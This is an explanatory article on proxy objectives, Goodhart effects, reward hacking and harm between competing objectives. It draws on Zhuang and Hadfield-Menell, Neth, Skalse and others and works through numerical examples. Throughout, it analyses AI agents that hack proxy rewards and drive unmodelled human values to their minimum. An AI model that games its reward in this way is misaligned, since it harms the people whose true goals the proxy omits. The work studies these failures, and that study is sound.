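# When optimising one agent's objective harms another's

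## What it means for one objective to be pursued at another's expense

An agent's objective is whatever the agent tries to increase, such as profit for a company or the chance of winning for a chess program. Economists and decision theorists write an objective as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback on its actions, researchers write it as a reward function. Usually more than one objective is at stake. Raising one may raise another, lower it or leave it unchanged, and theorists in economics, game theory and AI safety have tried to work out when to expect each result.

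The question comes up in two settings. In the first, two agents may each have their own objective, as when two farms draw on one river. In the second, a single agent acts while someone else has a stake in the result, often because that person gave the agent a target that only approximates what they want.

### Policies, returns and defaults

A policy is a rule for acting. For each state in which the agent may find itself, it gives the probability of each action. An agent that follows a policy passes through a sequence of states and actions and collects reward on the way, and the sum of that reward is the return. Later rewards usually count for less: with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.81. Since chance enters both the world and the policy, one policy can lead to many different sequences, and the expected return is the average over all of them.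 Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $R(s_t, a_t)$ the reward for the action taken in the state reached at time $t$.

Optimising an objective means searching for policies with a higher expected return. Optimisation pressure is how far that search goes. Karwowski and colleagues measure it on a scale from 0, where the agent picks its actions uniformly at random, to 1, where it follows the best policy for its objective.

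Gains and losses must also be measured against a default outcome, such as the status quo. Harm is then a fall in one objective below its value in the default outcome, which is close to ordinary usage. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) start from the account of harm they describe as the most widely accepted, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They then replace "without it" with a chosen default action, which is a placebo if the question is about a drug and standard clinical practice if it is about negligence.

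Their main example shows how much the comparison matters. A disease kills half of all untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, while a strong drug cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is 80% with either drug, because half of the patients the mild drug doesn't help recover anyway. But half of the patients the strong drug kills, or one in ten of all those who take it, would have recovered untreated, while the mild drug kills nobody. Expected return is also an average, so it can rise above the default even when some cases go worse than they would have by default. "No harm" in expected return is therefore a weaker assurance than "no harm" in every case.

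Choosing the default is the awkward part. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) requires that a person end up both worse off than under some alternative and below a default level of utility. Its definition takes the default as given, and the paper leaves the choice of default, which it calls more complicated, to its discussion of examples. Work on AI uses various defaults. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) measures losses from the world's initial state. In the comments under the online essay *When Goodharting is optimal*, its author measures them from a world in which nobody tries to raise or lower either objective.

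### Two agents, or one agent and a proxy

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort groups of agents by whether their objectives are identical, different but overlapping, or completely opposed. They put the vast majority of real strategic interactions in the middle group, where agents can gain from each other but also have conflicting interests.

With a single agent, the problem usually comes from a proxy, an objective that the agent optimises in place of the true objective. Designers use proxies because the true objective is hard to write down or measure. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content recommendation system, the designers leave out the community's well-being because it is extremely hard to measure, while ad revenue is easy to measure. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a traffic simulation in which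 the true objective is a low total commute time and the proxy is average speed. This proxy is sensible because, with ordinary human drivers, higher speeds are associated with shorter commutes.

A proxy can track the true objective under ordinary behaviour but stop tracking it under optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues give the example of exam marks, which track a student's knowledge until the incentive to score well is strong enough to make cheating attractive. In a Goodhart effect, the true objective at first rises with the proxy, then falls as the proxy continues to rise. The effect is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, whose maxim is popularly stated as saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

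A Goodhart effect is different from harm. If a true objective starts at a default of 4, rises to 7 and falls back to 5, there is a Goodhart effect but no harm, because it ends above the default. If it falls from 4 to 3 without ever rising, there is harm but no Goodhart effect. Laidlaw and colleagues use a base policy as the default, representing the ordinary behaviour that made the proxy look reasonable. They call it reward hacking when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy would have earned. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies the same test.

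On paper, the two-agent setting and the proxy setting look alike. Each has two expected returns, $J_1$ and $J_2$, that depend on what the acting agent does, and in each one wants to know whether some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions a hackable pair if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

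$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

They had proxies in mind and remark that the definition is oddly symmetric for that purpose. If moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ helps the proxy and hurts the true objective, moving back does the reverse. The inequalities don't depend on who holds which objective, so they apply just as well to A's profit and B's profit, or to the case that *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies, where one machine acts for two people with different utility functions.

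Only the two-agent setting adds strategic response. A true reward function ranks outcomes but cannot act. Its owner can replace a bad proxy, a remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse, but that is a change of target rather than a contest. A second agent has its own policy, so the result for each agent depends on what both do. As long as B's policy is fixed, A can treat B as part of the environment, and the single-agent mathematics still applies. Once B adapts, any change in A's behaviour also changes A's environment, since B may guard what it has, bargain or retaliate. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which covers groups of language-model agents working within an organisation, predicts that the tension between individual and shared goals will be most troublesome where agents interact long enough to adapt to one another's strategies.

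### Ten units between A and B

In a simple example, A and B share ten units of a resource, and each one's objective equals the number of units it holds. By default, A holds 2 and B holds 4. The remaining four units are slack, meaning unused resources that let one objective rise without taking from another. A can go from 2 to 6 while B keeps its 4, but that uses up the slack. Every further unit A gains has to come from B, and if A reaches its maximum of 10, B is left with nothing.

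The Pareto boundary is the set of attainable outcomes in which one objective can't be raised without lowering another. Here it consists of all the divisions that use up the ten units. The default (2, 4) lies inside it, while (6, 4) and (10, 0) both lie on it. B keeps its four units at (6, 4) but loses them all at (10, 0), so an outcome on the boundary can still harm B. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome off the boundary when objectives partly overlap, so they would call (2, 4) a conflict, because four units go to waste, but not (10, 0).

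Whether B counts as worse off also depends on the default. If the default is an even split of (5, 5), B is already worse off at (6, 4), even though B's four units are the same under any default.

A and B have competing objectives in this example. They draw on the same limited resource, but neither gains merely because the other does badly. If B holds 4 units, it does equally well whether A holds 2 or 6. Objectives are antagonistic when a gain to one is in itself a loss to the other. Suppose B's objective is now the negative of A's holding. By default, A stands at 2 and B at −2. If A takes the four spare units, it rises to 6 and B falls to −6. The same move left B no worse off before, but now B loses as much as A gains. A larger stock would not help. With 20 units, a competing B could keep its 4 while A rose to 16, but an antagonistic B could fall to −20. Every outcome, including the default,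 is on the Pareto boundary, because nothing raises one objective without lowering the other.

A situation is zero-sum if the agents' gains and losses, measured from the default outcome, always add up to zero. The antagonistic pair is zero-sum whatever the default, but the competing pair is zero-sum only if the default leaves no slack and nobody wastes anything afterwards.

*When Goodharting is optimal* makes the same distinction between antagonistic rewards and independent rewards that compete over limited resources. Its example of antagonism is between a reward for keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism, the ethical view that gives weight only to reducing suffering. Full antagonism between a proxy and a true objective is a marginal case. Optimising the negative of the true reward would certainly lower the true reward, but Laidlaw and colleagues do not call this reward hacking,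 because they do not consider the negative a reasonable proxy. Their definition requires the proxy and the true reward to correlate positively under the base policy. We should therefore expect outright antagonism mainly between agents, or between people whose opposed values a single machine has to serve.

### Visit frequencies and the attainable set

With ten units to divide, anyone can list the possible outcomes. For an agent that acts over many steps, visit frequencies take the place of that list. Count how often an agent following a given policy is in each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. The expected return is then a weighted sum: multiply each frequency by the reward for that state and action, and add up the results. Take a robot that spends 70% of its discounted time on a left-hand square and 30% on a right-hand one. An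 objective that pays 1 on the left and nothing on the right comes to 0.7. An objective that pays 2 on the right and nothing on the left comes to 0.6. In symbols,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^{\pi}(s,a)\, R(s,a),$$

where $\eta^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the visit frequency of action $a$ in state $s$ under policy $\pi$. (Laidlaw and colleagues scale the frequencies to add up to one, as in the robot example, and Karwowski and colleagues do not; the ranking of policies is the same.)

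In this form, the frequencies depend on the policy and the environment, and the objective determines only the weights. Two objectives are therefore two sets of weights on the same list of frequencies, whether they belong to two agents or one is a designer's objective and the other a badly chosen proxy for it.

Many lists of visit frequencies are unattainable. For example, a robot cannot spend all its time on a far square if it has to travel there first. The attainable lists form a convex shape, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the shape stays inside it. This holds because an agent can mix policies. If it tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between two policies, its expected visit frequencies lie exactly halfway between theirs, and a biased coin gives any other point on the line between them. For this to work, the agent must toss only once. In a hallway example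 from Skalse and colleagues, mixing "always go left" with "always go right" means picking a direction and sticking to it. An agent that tossed again at every step would keep changing direction and visit quite different places.

For worlds with finitely many states and actions, Karwowski and colleagues prove that the attainable set is the smallest convex shape containing the points that belong to deterministic policies, which never choose actions at random. There are finitely many of these policies, so the shape is a polytope, with flat faces and corners. With two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies and four visit frequencies. The environment's rules let only two of the frequencies vary freely, so the attainable set is a flat figure with at most four corners. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has a similar picture, in which every conceivable way of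 dividing time among the states is a point in an equilateral triangle and the attainable divisions fill only part of it.

Critch and Russell show that the same argument works for pairs of expected utilities. In their example, a robot can give a cake to Alice, give it to Bob, or cut it in half. A whole cake is worth 30 to the person who gets it, half a cake 20, and no cake 0. The three options give utilities of (30, 0), (0, 30) and (20, 20), and choosing between them at random can give any pair of expected utilities in the triangle between those points. Tossing a fair coin for the whole cake gives expected utilities of (15, 15), which is worse for both than cutting it. The Pareto boundary bulges outwards through (20, 20) because a second half-cake adds less utility than the first. In the ten-unit example, the last unit is worth as much as the first, so the boundary is a straight line from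 (10, 0) to (0, 10).

On such a graph, A's progress is a path that starts inside the shape at (2, 4) and runs straight towards higher values for A until it meets the boundary at (6, 4). From there it can only follow the boundary, and each further gain for A lowers B's value. For the antagonistic pair, the shape is a line with no interior, so A's gains lower B's value from the start.

Sources differ on how often to expect that slide. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that it is the normal result of strong optimisation when resources are scarce, and they support this with a theorem on what happens to the features that a proxy leaves out. Karwowski and colleagues say it depends on how far the two objectives differ and how much optimisation pressure the agent applies. *When Goodharting is optimal* and the discussion beneath it attribute the slide mainly to opposed preferences rather than scarcity,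 since people who share limited resources can still all gain, as they do in most of the economy.

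## The view that scarce resources make harm the normal result

Once an agent has used up any spare resources, it can further increase its own objective only by taking resources from something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue from this that if a proxy leaves out some of the things people value, the agent will keep moving resources away from those things, and people will eventually be worse off than if they had never switched it on. They intend this to hold for any fixed proxy that leaves something out, any starting point and any optimisation method.

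The idea was already familiar before Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, traced the idea to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had written that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The meta-reviewer valued the paper for "formalizing accepted lore". A formal version is useful here mainly because it shows which assumptions produce the harm.

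### Features, lower bounds and a budget

In the model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. More of any feature is better, so the true objective, $U$, rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay put. Each feature $i$ has a lower bound $b_i$, below which it cannot fall. A cost function $C$ stands for limited resources. It too rises with every feature, and a state is affordable only if $C$ is zero or less. The attainable states are therefore

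$$S = \{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ s_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i \,\}.$$

The proxy depends on only some of the features and increases with each of them. The agent moves the world from its initial state along a continuous path through attainable states, and the proxy eventually converges to its highest attainable value. The path is otherwise unrestricted, so the agent may use up the slack before it takes anything from the features the proxy omits, or it may start taking from them at once.

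In a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, a contributor named Flo suggests thinking of the limited resource as money. It could also be the ten units that A and B share. The two features are then A's holding and B's holding, the budget is ten units, the lower bound for each feature is zero, and A's objective is a proxy that counts only A's holding.

### Why uncounted features fall to their minimum

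The paper's first theorem is that if the world settles in a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the proxy has reached its maximum but some uncounted feature is above its lower bound. Lowering that feature slightly would free some resources, because every feature takes more resources as it increases, and it would not change the proxy. The agent could then use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy does count. This would raise the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that it was at its maximum.

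Applied to the ten units, the theorem gives (10, 0), with all ten going to A. B loses everything even though A gains nothing from B's loss itself, so competing objectives are enough to produce this result without being antagonistic.

The proof also covers more proxies than the model was built for. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the proof requires the proxy to rise with the features it counts, but does not use the assumption that true utility rises with every feature. Suppose people care only about $x$, and an agent maximises $y$ because the two have been correlated in the past. If both draw on the same budget, the agent drives $x$ to its minimum. Neth takes this to explain why a correlation that held under ordinary conditions can vanish under optimisation pressure.

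The proof depends on a single shared budget. One of the NeurIPS reviewers complained that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work", and this matters most for the cost function. Because cost rises with every feature, lowering one always frees resources that the agent can spend on any other. Real resources are often less convertible. A farm can irrigate its fields with water that another farm leaves in the river, but it can't use its neighbour's sunshine. If an uncounted feature used only resources that couldn't raise any counted feature, lowering it would free nothing of value to the agent, and the proof would give no reason for it to fall.

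Some features that the objective leaves out also support the ones it includes. A website that makes its users miserable may lose them and the ad revenue they bring, so up to a point, higher well-being allows more revenue. The model excludes this case because it assumes that raising any feature only uses up budget. "Scarce resources" therefore has a strong meaning here, which is that every feature competes with every other one at the limit of the budget.

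### When the loss has no floor

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call their first theorem unsurprising and add that the final state may not be bad, because people may care so little about the uncounted features that they lose hardly anything. The second theorem is about when people must lose, and it depends on a condition called compactness.

The condition is that, for every level of true utility $u$, the set of states that are within budget and worth at least $u$ is compact, ignoring the lower bounds for now. A compact set is bounded and includes its own edges. Roughly, the agent cannot keep pushing the world further in any direction without running out of budget or dropping below $u$.

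Neth gives a simple case where the condition fails. The budget is $x + y \le 5$, true utility is $x + 2y$, and the proxy is $y$. Each unit of resources moved from $x$ to $y$ removes 1 unit of true utility and adds 2, so people keep gaining however far $x$ falls. The agent that maximises $y$ therefore also maximises true utility, wherever the lower bounds lie.

According to the theorem, if the condition holds, fully optimising any incomplete proxy brings true utility down to any given level $u$ or below, however low $u$ is, provided that the lower bound of an uncounted feature is low enough.

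The proof reuses the trick from the first theorem. The attainable states worth at least $u$ form a compact set, so the proxy reaches a highest value somewhere in it. Lowering an uncounted feature a little from that point frees resources that can raise a counted one. The proxy is then higher than anywhere in the set, so the new state must lie outside it. Since the new state is still attainable, its true utility must be below $u$. As the agent pushes the proxy towards its overall maximum, it therefore has to leave the states worth $u$ or more. The lower bound matters only at the step that lowers the uncounted feature, which must have room to fall.

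Within the model, compactness is necessary as well as sufficient for the guarantee of unlimited loss. If compactness fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy, and a path for the agent, along which the proxy rises as far as possible while true utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

To say which values and resources meet the condition, they define the sensitivity of a feature as the utility gained per unit of extra cost,

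$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\left(\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}\right)^{-1}.$$

Compactness follows if each feature's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the feature grows (a form of diminishing returns), if utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one per feature, and if a further unit of any feature always costs at least some fixed amount. The first condition is mild, but the second rules out features that are worth more in combination, and one NeurIPS reviewer called it "an incredibly strong assumption". Compactness can still hold when the second condition fails.

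### A content recommender with four features

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The model represents the limits on users' attention and screen space by requiring the squares of the four values to add up to at most 100.

The best state gives each feature a value of 5. Each square is 25, so the four squares use up the budget, and the total is 20. Now suppose the proxy is the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality. Maximising it splits the whole budget equally between these two, so each square is 50 and each value is about 7.07. Diversity and well-being fall to their lower bounds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give no figures for these bounds, but zero is the natural choice, since the square of a number rises with the number only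 from zero upwards. With both bounds at zero, the total is about 14.1. A proxy that counted three features would give a total of about 17.3, and one that counted a single feature would give 10.

Whether 14.1 is a loss depends on the default outcome. The paper describes a start with high diversity and well-being, such as a chronological or random ranking would give. Suppose ad revenue and engagement quality start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each. The squares add up to 80 and the total is 16. If the system first uses up the slack, the two counted features rise to about 3.74 each and the total to 19.5. Raising them further requires lowering diversity and well-being. If those two fall together, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when all four features are at 5, and then falls back to 16, when the counted features are at 7 and the others at 1. The last 0.07 on each counted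 feature uses up the remaining unit of diversity and of well-being, and the total drops to 14.1.

This is both a Goodhart effect and a harm, and it follows the same curve as in the paper, with true utility rising, levelling off and then falling quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report a loss whichever two features are counted. But if diversity and well-being start at 4 instead of 6, the initial total is 12, and the same final state is an improvement.

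The paper attributes the losses in this example to the second theorem, which is not quite right. The compactness condition holds, but the square of a negative number grows as the number falls, so pushing diversity to −3 would use up budget instead of freeing it. A system that maximises the proxy would therefore leave diversity at zero even if the lower bound were far below that. The total would still end at 14.1, so people can end up worse off than they started, but only by a limited amount.

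### Lower bounds and limits on how bad things can get

Neth makes two objections to the second theorem, and both concern how bad things can get. His example has two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True utility is $x + y$, neither feature can go below zero, and the budget is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

Each further unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. The best state divides the budget evenly, with $x$ and $y$ both at about 3.32 and a total of about 6.64. An agent that maximises happiness alone pushes beauty down to zero, which still uses $2^0 = 1$ unit of the budget and leaves 19 for happiness. Happiness then reaches about 4.25, which is also the total.

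If the world starts at (3, 3), with a total of 6, the agent does harm. If it starts at (2, 2), with a total of 4, the agent leaves people slightly better off. From either start, the world can pass through (4, 2), where the total is 6 and the budget is fully used. Gaining the last quarter of a unit of happiness then means losing two units of beauty. Both cases therefore show a Goodhart effect, but only the world that began at (3, 3) ends below its default.

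Compactness holds in this example, so the theorem applies, but it does not guarantee harm from (2, 2) because beauty cannot go below zero. If beauty could fall to −1, the agent would drive it there, and the final total would be about 3.29, below the starting value of 4. With a lower bound of −10, the total would be about −5.68, although happiness would be less than 0.1 higher than with the bound at zero. The unlimited loss in the theorem comes from trades like these, where the agent gives up more and more of an uncounted feature for a tiny gain in a counted one.

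In practice, then, whether optimisation causes harm depends mostly on the features' lower bounds. Flo's summary in the Alignment Newsletter lists conditions under which using the AI system is worse than not using it, the first being that the minimum values are low enough for the system to cause damage. A feature such as community well-being can fall a long way, whereas even the worst value for the variety of fonts on a website would hardly matter.

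The other objection is that compactness excludes many reasonable objectives. Suppose there is a limit to how bad things can get, so utility has a floor $u$. Every feasible state is then worth at least $u$, including states in which some feature has fallen without limit, so the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ is unbounded and compactness fails. Neth finds this exclusion implausible. He adds that unbounded utilities cause their own problems in decisions under uncertainty.

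The theorem's exclusion of utility functions with a floor also seems misguided. An S-shaped curve can map the totals in his example into the range between 0 and 1 while keeping their order. An agent that maximises happiness alone still ends in the same corner, and people who started at (3, 3) still prefer where they were. Yet the theorem no longer applies, because the new utility function has a floor. A condition that can fail when neither the preferences nor the outcome has changed is a poor explanation of why proxies do harm.

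Later work suggests that the worry still applies when there is a limit on how bad things can get. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) derives results for cases in which the attainable states, and therefore the values people place on them, are bounded. In this paper, a proxy may count every feature and go wrong by weighting them differently. If people value $2a + b$ and the agent maximises $a + 2b$, the agent will tend to choose states with more $b$ than people want. A proxy that pushes the world to a value of $\eta$ or less exists exactly when some state that could be the optimum of such a proxy is worth $\eta$ or less to people. Catastrophe is therefore possible even when utility is bounded, if people would regard one of these attainable optima as catastrophic. However, this result establishes only that some such proxy exists, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wanted a guarantee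 for every proxy that leaves something out.

Another argument depends on how much information a proxy contains. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximises expected proxy reward will bring about a catastrophe unless specifying the proxy takes an astronomical number of bits. An uninformed policy would do better, because it at least maintains the present level of performance. The paper also gives a more hopeful result, which requires a condition on how much uninformed policies differ in quality. Under that condition, however few bits the designers supply, some proxy improves on the present level if they limit the agent's capabilities enough.

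### Agents left out of a bargain

Neth accepts that proxies often do harm and proposes two conditions of his own to explain why. Under the weaker one, Minimal Balance, every attainable state that maximises true utility has at least one uncounted feature above its lower bound. By the first theorem, maximising the proxy puts every uncounted feature at its lower bound. So if Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy cannot also maximise true utility.

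Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing the features to agents bargaining over fixed resources. The true objective represents the best solution to the bargain, and the proxy represents the best solution for a group that includes only some of the agents. The uncounted features are the agents outside this group. Minimal Balance then amounts to the claim that the best bargain gives at least something to someone outside the group. Neth considers this plausible and consistent with the axiomatic theory of bargaining that John Nash began in 1950.

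In the earlier cake example, a robot that served only Alice would give her the whole cake and leave Bob with nothing, just as optimising a proxy leaves the features it omits at their minimum. But Bob, unlike a feature, could protest or cut himself a slice, and Neth lists such strategic interaction among the model's omissions.

However, falling short of the best bargain is different from being harmed. If B has nothing by default, an agent that ignores B cannot reduce B's holding. Likewise, Minimal Balance holds for the happiness-maximising agent from either starting point, although people do better than their default if they start at (2, 2).

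To prove that harm occurs, Neth strengthens the condition to Actual Balance. This requires that some uncounted feature be above its lower bound in the starting state, and that every attainable state with that feature at its lower bound be worse than the starting state. Together with the first theorem, this implies that an agent that keeps optimising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they were at the start. The condition correctly separates his two starting states. The best attainable total with beauty at zero is 4.25, so the condition holds at (3, 3), where the total is 6, but fails at (2, 2), where it is 4.

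His everyday example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Up to a point, it might accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for many more of them. But if its current papers have some significance, and entirely insignificant ones, however many, would be worse than the present state, then Actual Balance holds and the department should not maximise its number of publications.

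Actual Balance does come close to assuming its conclusion. If the agent will drive a feature to its minimum, and people would be worse off in any state where that feature is at its minimum, harm follows in one step. That leaves the empirical question of whether the proxy omits some feature whose complete loss no gain elsewhere could make up for. Neth thinks it usually does, because the world as we find it is at least somewhat balanced, often for reasons we don't fully understand. This is plausible for a proxy as narrow as a publication count, but less obviously right for a broad proxy whose omissions are minor.

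Actual Balance can also fail in cases where harm occurs. In the content example that started at a total of 16, a state with no community well-being but 5.77 of each other feature has a total of 17.3. Gains elsewhere could therefore make up for the loss of well-being alone, and the same is true of diversity, so the condition fails. But a system that counts only ad revenue and engagement quality removes both well-being and diversity, and the total falls to 14.1. The condition would cover this case if it compared the start with states in which all the uncounted features are at their lower bounds.

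Unlike compactness, both conditions still hold when utilities are compressed, because Actual Balance depends only on how people rank states, and Minimal Balance only on which states they consider best. Neither condition assumes that utility can fall without limit, but they also do not imply that the loss is unlimited.

Whether a proxy is worth using depends partly on the size of the loss, because finding and measuring the true objective also takes resources. Neth measures the loss in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the gap between the best attainable state and the proxy's optimum, about 2.4 in his example. Actual proxy loss is the gap between the starting state and the proxy's optimum, 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). If pursuing the true objective takes resources worth 0.5 on the same scale, an organisation should pursue it from either start. If it takes resources worth 3, the organisation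 should optimise the proxy from (2, 2) and leave things alone from (3, 3).

The first theorem concerns only where the agent ends up. It doesn't show how long the agent takes to get there or how much people gain along the way, and Neth notes that working this out would require further assumptions about the agent's path. Harm can therefore fairly be called the normal result of a long process of optimisation under a shared budget, but the theorem doesn't show that the agent's first improvement will cause harm.

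### Changing the proxy over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose remedies for the harm they predict. The simplest is to forbid the agent to change any feature that the proxy doesn't include. Every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in true utility, because the other features stay fixed. In the ten-unit example, A would stop at (6, 4), having taken only the spare units. In the content example, diversity and well-being would stay at 6 and the total would stop at 19.5. This restriction never leaves people worse off, but it may keep them from reaching the best state.

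The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. A human regularly checks the state of the world and either gives the agent a new proxy or switches it off. This isn't enough on its own, because in the worst case the agent destroys a huge amount of an uncounted feature for a tiny gain in a counted one before the human can react. The only safe choice is then to switch the agent off immediately. The remedy therefore also assumes that the agent is efficient, meaning that it takes from uncounted features only what it needs for the counted ones. If the proxy then counts the features that are currently most sensitive, a small enough rise in the proxy also raises true utility. The human must replace the proxy before the agent has moved too far for this to hold. Flo observes in the Alignment Newsletter that the frequency of these updates matters even if the agent's changes are reversible.

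Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, the proxy includes only the most sensitive feature and the least sensitive one, and the agent keeps everything else constant, so resources move from the feature where they matter least to the one where they matter most.

In the content example, sensitivity is highest where a feature's value is lowest. From the start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, the first proxy might count ad revenue and diversity. Letting each proxy run to its optimum before changing it gives these results:

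| Features the proxy counts | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Ad revenue and diversity | 5.48 | 2 | 5.48 | 6 | 18.95 |
| Engagement quality and well-being | 5.48 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.90 |
| Ad revenue and engagement quality | 5 | 5 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.95 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

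Using four incomplete proxies in turn leads to the best state, but an agent that pursued any one of them to the end, and was free to change the other features, would leave people's utility at 14.1. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the paper's supplement, gives a cleaner version of the paper's general proof. Utility rises at every step until no improvement remains. All the features must then have equal sensitivity and the budget must be spent, since otherwise a further transfer would help. If utility is concave and cost is convex, so that further gains in a feature never add more utility or use less of the budget than earlier ones, no other state within the budget can be better.

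Neth replies that the remedy assumes people have already solved the problem that made them use proxies. The second step in the table already requires a proxy for community well-being, which the designers had left out because it was extremely hard to measure. To choose the right pair of features, the human also has to know every feature's sensitivity, which requires knowing the true objective. A NeurIPS reviewer made the same point and concluded that someone who knew the true objective could give it to the agent directly.

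An agent also cannot easily keep the other features constant when nobody can measure them, and sometimes it shouldn't try. The same reviewer imagined a growing tree whose height is not part of the proxy. To keep the height constant, the agent would have to keep cutting the tree.

Neth also objects that the result relies on compactness. This seems to be his least serious complaint. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* uses compactness to guarantee that a best state exists, and Neth notes that the attainable set is compact once one includes the lower bounds.

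He does think that changing the proxy can sometimes help. He suggests optimising the best available proxy, stopping when things get worse, and then looking for a better one, and he likens this to early stopping in reinforcement learning. The method requires only a sense of whether life is improving overall, not a measurement of each feature. Even that may be hard to judge, because the damage may appear long after the optimisation that caused it. A decline may also have some other cause, such as a natural disaster or an adversary, in which case stopping the agent could make matters worse.

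## The view that almost any two different objectives can conflict

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof assumes a budget under which every feature competes with every other. Two other arguments don't need this assumption. Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly any two objectives that differ at all are a hackable pair, meaning that some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives the second argument, which concerns how much information a safe proxy needs.

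### A robot that cleans three rooms

Skalse and colleagues illustrate hackable pairs with a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a reward, and the robot's return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. The owner cares equally about all three rooms, so the true reward is (1, 1, 1).

Suppose the owner asks only for the attic and the bedroom, which makes the proxy (1, 1, 0). This pair is not hackable. To raise its proxy score, the robot must clean at least one more of the two counted rooms. That adds at least 1 to the true return, and skipping the kitchen subtracts at most 1. If the owner asks only for the attic, the proxy is (1, 0, 0) and the pair becomes hackable. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on both measures, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 2 to the owner.

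A proxy can also include every room but score them all equally. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 and the proxy scores each as 1, this pair of objectives is not hackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although together they are worth only 2.5.

Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a proxy can leave things out if together they matter less than any one thing it includes. The rule works when the included rooms are worth the same, but can fail when they aren't. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 0.8, and the proxy assigns them 1, 1.5 and 0. The omitted kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms, yet a robot that switches from the attic and kitchen to the bedroom raises its proxy score from 1 to 1.5 and lowers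 the true return from 1.8 to 1.5.

Nothing is scarce in this example. The robot can clean the whole house, which is the best it can do under all of these reward functions, so the Pareto boundary is a single point. A pair of reward functions can therefore be hackable even if they share a best policy, as long as they rank some two policies in opposite orders.

### Why random policies make nearly every pair hackable

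So far the robot either cleans a room or skips it. Now suppose it can also act at random, and consider only the attic and the kitchen. One objective counts only the attic, (1, 0), and the other counts both rooms, (1, 1). Multiplying their matching entries and adding the results gives 1, which is above zero, so the two are positively related. They are not hackable either when the robot can only clean or skip each room.

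With random choices, a policy is a pair of probabilities. Suppose the robot cleans each room half the time, then changes to cleaning the attic 60% of the time and the kitchen 30%. The attic-only return rises from 0.5 to 0.6, while the return for both rooms falls from 1 to 0.9. This is a small step in the direction (1, −2), and the products show why the objectives part:

$$(1,0)\cdot(1,-2) = 1, \qquad (1,1)\cdot(1,-2) = 1 - 2 = -1.$$

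The theorem generalises this to any environment with finitely many states and actions. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which means that the agent can start from some policy in the set and make any sufficiently small change to its action probabilities without leaving the set. One such set is the set of all policies that choose actions, possibly at random, based only on the current state. If two reward functions are not hackable on a set of this kind, and neither gives every policy the same return, they rank all the policies in the set in the same order. A non-constant reward function and twice that function are not hackable, because they rank every policy alike. The paper's abstract puts the result more loosely, as if one of the two reward functions had to be constant.

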